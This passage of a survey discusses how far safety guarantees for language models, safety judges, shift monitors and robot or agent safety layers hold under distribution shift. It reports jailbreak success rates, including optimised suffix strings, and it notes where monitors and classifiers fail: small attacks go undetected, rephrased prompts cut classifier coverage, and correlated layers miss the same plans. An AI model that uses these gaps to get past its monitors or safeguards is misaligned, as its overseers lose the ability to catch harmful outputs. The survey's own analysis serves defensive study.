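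A large distance between individual prompts also does not rule out a structured set, such as one that allows only the mix of topics to change. Kumar and colleagues sorted the prompts into 12 categories. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, made up 2.1% of training prompts and 11.8% of benchmark prompts. The total variation distance between the training and benchmark category distributions is only about 0.25.

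With standard safety training, the rates measured in each category give 19% harmful answers at the training mix and 22% at the benchmark mix. The worst mix within 0.25 of the training mix gives about 30%. That is still poor for a safety system, but it is a far more informative bound than the one from the ball over individual prompts, which allows more than 90%.

The 30% figure assumes that the failure rate within each category stays the same, but attackers can raise that rate by keeping the topic and changing the wording, for example by adding a string of characters that a program has optimised to make the model comply. Across five kinds of attack, the same models gave harmful answers in 37.4% of attempts on average. The attacks used different lists of requests, so the comparison with 30% is rough, but it still shows why a guarantee for these models cannot rely on a list of topics in the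 way that a guarantee for a car can rely on a list of weather conditions.

A Wasserstein ball would need a distance between texts that reflects what makes the model fail. The number of changed words is a poor measure, because adding "not" to a medical instruction reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it.

### Restricting the model to one task

Mukundan and colleagues accept that it may be possible to define a defensible input distribution for a bounded workflow. Medical summarisation is a good candidate because the inputs are documents of a known type and a clinician can check the output.

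*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a checking step to an existing summariser. The step flags summary sentences that the source may not support and marks important source sentences that the summary may have left out. The target was to leave at most 15% of omissions unmarked, on average over documents. The method starts with cautious thresholds, tests progressively stricter selection on calibration documents, and stops when it can no longer confirm the target with 95% confidence.

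They then applied the omission thresholds from each of five datasets to the other four. The datasets included doctor–patient conversations, radiology reports and research articles. In 19 of the 20 transfers, the share of omissions left unmarked stayed within 15%, and in the remaining one it was 15.5%. No guarantee covers these results. The thresholds had left only 2.0–10.4% of omissions unmarked on their own datasets, which gave them some margin below 15%. Because they were this cautious, the clinician had to review 62–72% of the source sentences on the three datasets with the longest documents.

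The check for unsupported sentences was less robust to a change in record length. The target was for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unflagged error. When the check was calibrated on short hospital discharge records, 17.5% of summaries of long records contained one.

An engineer could turn the margin into a guarantee by adding a total variation radius. Thresholds certified at 10% would keep the average at or below 15% at any hospital where at most 5% of documents are of a new kind and the rest follow the calibration distribution. Switching to an entirely different kind of document would still require recalibration.

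The limits also depend on who defines an omission. Bedi and colleagues used labels from GPT-5. On 15 conversations, the unmarked share was 3.3% using those labels, 6.7% using one clinician's labels, and 21.0% using another's.

### Certifying a judge

Developers can guarantee a smaller component that checks the general-purpose model instead of guaranteeing the model itself. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies judges, which are language models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. The method adapts an existing judge using very few adjustable parameters. The certified error rate is the error on the training data plus an allowance that grows with the number of bits needed to store the adaptation.

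In one setting, they reduced this from 576 bits to 80. With about 300,000 labelled examples, 80 bits add only about one percentage point to an error rate near 20%. With 792 examples, the same 80 bits would raise a measured error of 10% to a limit of about 27%. On BeaverTails, the largest dataset, the certified error rates for five judges ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. At that size, more data would barely lower these rates, because the judges' own errors account for most of them.

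The certificate holds only if the prompts and the monitored model's weights, sampling settings and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) stay the same. Lamb and colleagues leave changes to any of these for future work. Developers could again allow for a change in 5% of cases, which would raise a certified figure of 16.9% to 21.9%, but they would need evidence for the 5% figure after every update.

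A judge can also have a low overall error rate and still miss unsafe responses. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a judge that labels every response safe has an error rate of 1% but misses all the unsafe ones. A safety contract therefore needs a separate limit on the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses.

### Monitoring and recalibrating

A provider that cannot predict a shift can try to detect it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that compares the scores of the latest 100 or 200 prompts with earlier scores. In 86.8% of 800 simulated streams, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-prompt window, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

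The simulated change was drastic, from harmless prompts to almost entirely harmful ones. In a separate simulation with a window of 100, the monitor detected 80% of shifts only when at least a fifth of the prompts changed, and detection then took about 365 prompts. A test that adds up small deviations over time could detect a change in 4% of prompts, but only after about 930 prompts. Neither method would catch an attacker who sends a handful of prompts. Ordinary variety can also cause false alarms. The false-alarm rate of one classifier's monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless traffic came from five sources instead of one.

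After an alarm, Leong reweighted the calibration data to try to restore the coverage of the classifiers' prediction sets to the 90% target. This had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers. The old and new prompts were so easy to separate that every calibration example received the same minimum weight, which is much the same as no reweighting. Rephrased harmful prompts cut the coverage of the Llama Guard classifier from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting recovered only 1.5 percentage points.

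Compressing the features to 32 numbers before estimating the weights worked better on a collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), where Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. But the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the correct answers had changed along with the inputs. The theory of weighted conformal prediction does not cover that change, and Leong describes the method as a heuristic without a guarantee.

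Online recalibration would avoid the need for weights, but providers rarely learn soon enough whether a response was harmful.

### Layers of contracts for agents

An agent can do damage through its actions as well as its words. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three successive checks, each with its own contract. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it:

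1. The user layer compares the plan with the request and the rules, such as not disturbing residents during rest periods.
2. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in its surroundings. It blocks a visit to a restricted room and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor.
3. The functional layer corrects movements as they happen, for example to limit the force of the arm.

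They argue that no one-time check can replace these, because the necessary information arrives at different times. A filter that screens the plan before the robot leaves cannot detect a person who steps into the corridor later.

If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If three layers each succeed in 99% of runs, all three succeed together in at least 97%, whether or not their failures are independent. For a system target of 99.9%, each layer could fail in at most 0.033% of runs. Showing that all three layers meet this limit with 95% joint confidence would take about 12,000 independent, failure-free runs per layer, all drawn from the distribution of tasks in deployment.

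That last condition brings back the problem of distribution shift. Bensalem and colleagues list drift in deployment and the dependence between successive steps of a run among the open problems. They suggest contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to how far an assumption fails, much as a Lipschitz bound does. Such contracts need a distance between behaviours, and they acknowledge that nobody has a suitable one for the meanings that language models handle. The functional layer deals with speed, force and position, which do have such distances, so it is the most promising place to apply the methods used on the emergency brake.

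When several layers use the same language model, they may fail together. The formula remains valid in that case, but developers who count on one layer to catch another's mistakes can't multiply the miss rates. Two checks that each miss 1% of dangerous plans together miss 0.01% if their errors are independent, and 1% if they always miss the same plans.

### Robots and vehicles

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Research from 2026 concentrates on detecting their failures. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that existing detectors generally rely on calibration under the original conditions. It finds that training and calibrating a detector on altered examples can improve detection under shift. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) looks inside a robot's model for signs that precede failure. The paper calls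 its alarm threshold "a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee", because conformal guarantees assume exchangeable data.

The situation in driving is similar. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews systems in which a vision-language model influences the plan, the controller's settings or the driving itself, and finds that none has a safety guarantee built into its structure.

One way around this is to have another component check the actions that the large model proposes. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) does this with safety shields based on a model of the robot. If a shield provably works for every proposed command in a specified range of states, its guarantee in those states does not depend on how the large model chooses its commands.

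A shield with a learned component is harder to guarantee. Suppose a vision-language model chooses the car's speed and following distance, and the emergency brake can override it. If the model follows other cars more closely than the test drivers did, the distance estimator receives more images of nearby cars, and the brake has less time to act. The engineers have to recheck the estimator's contract for the new mix of distances and recheck the brake, even though neither component has changed.

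### Which uses admit a guarantee

A meaningful guarantee requires either a justified limit on the inputs or a claim that holds for every input.

| Use | What a guarantee can cover |
|---|---|
| Public chatbot on any topic | No failure rate in deployment, only results on the tested prompts |
| Resistance to people who search for failures | Only limits that hold for every input, such as a missing permission |
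| Summaries of one kind of document | An error rate for documents like those in the calibration set, with a margin for a stated share of new ones |
| Judge for a fixed model and workflow | An error rate that lapses when the model, its settings or the prompts change |
| Agent or robot with a separate safety layer | The permissions or physical quantities that the layer controls, but not whether the plan is sensible |
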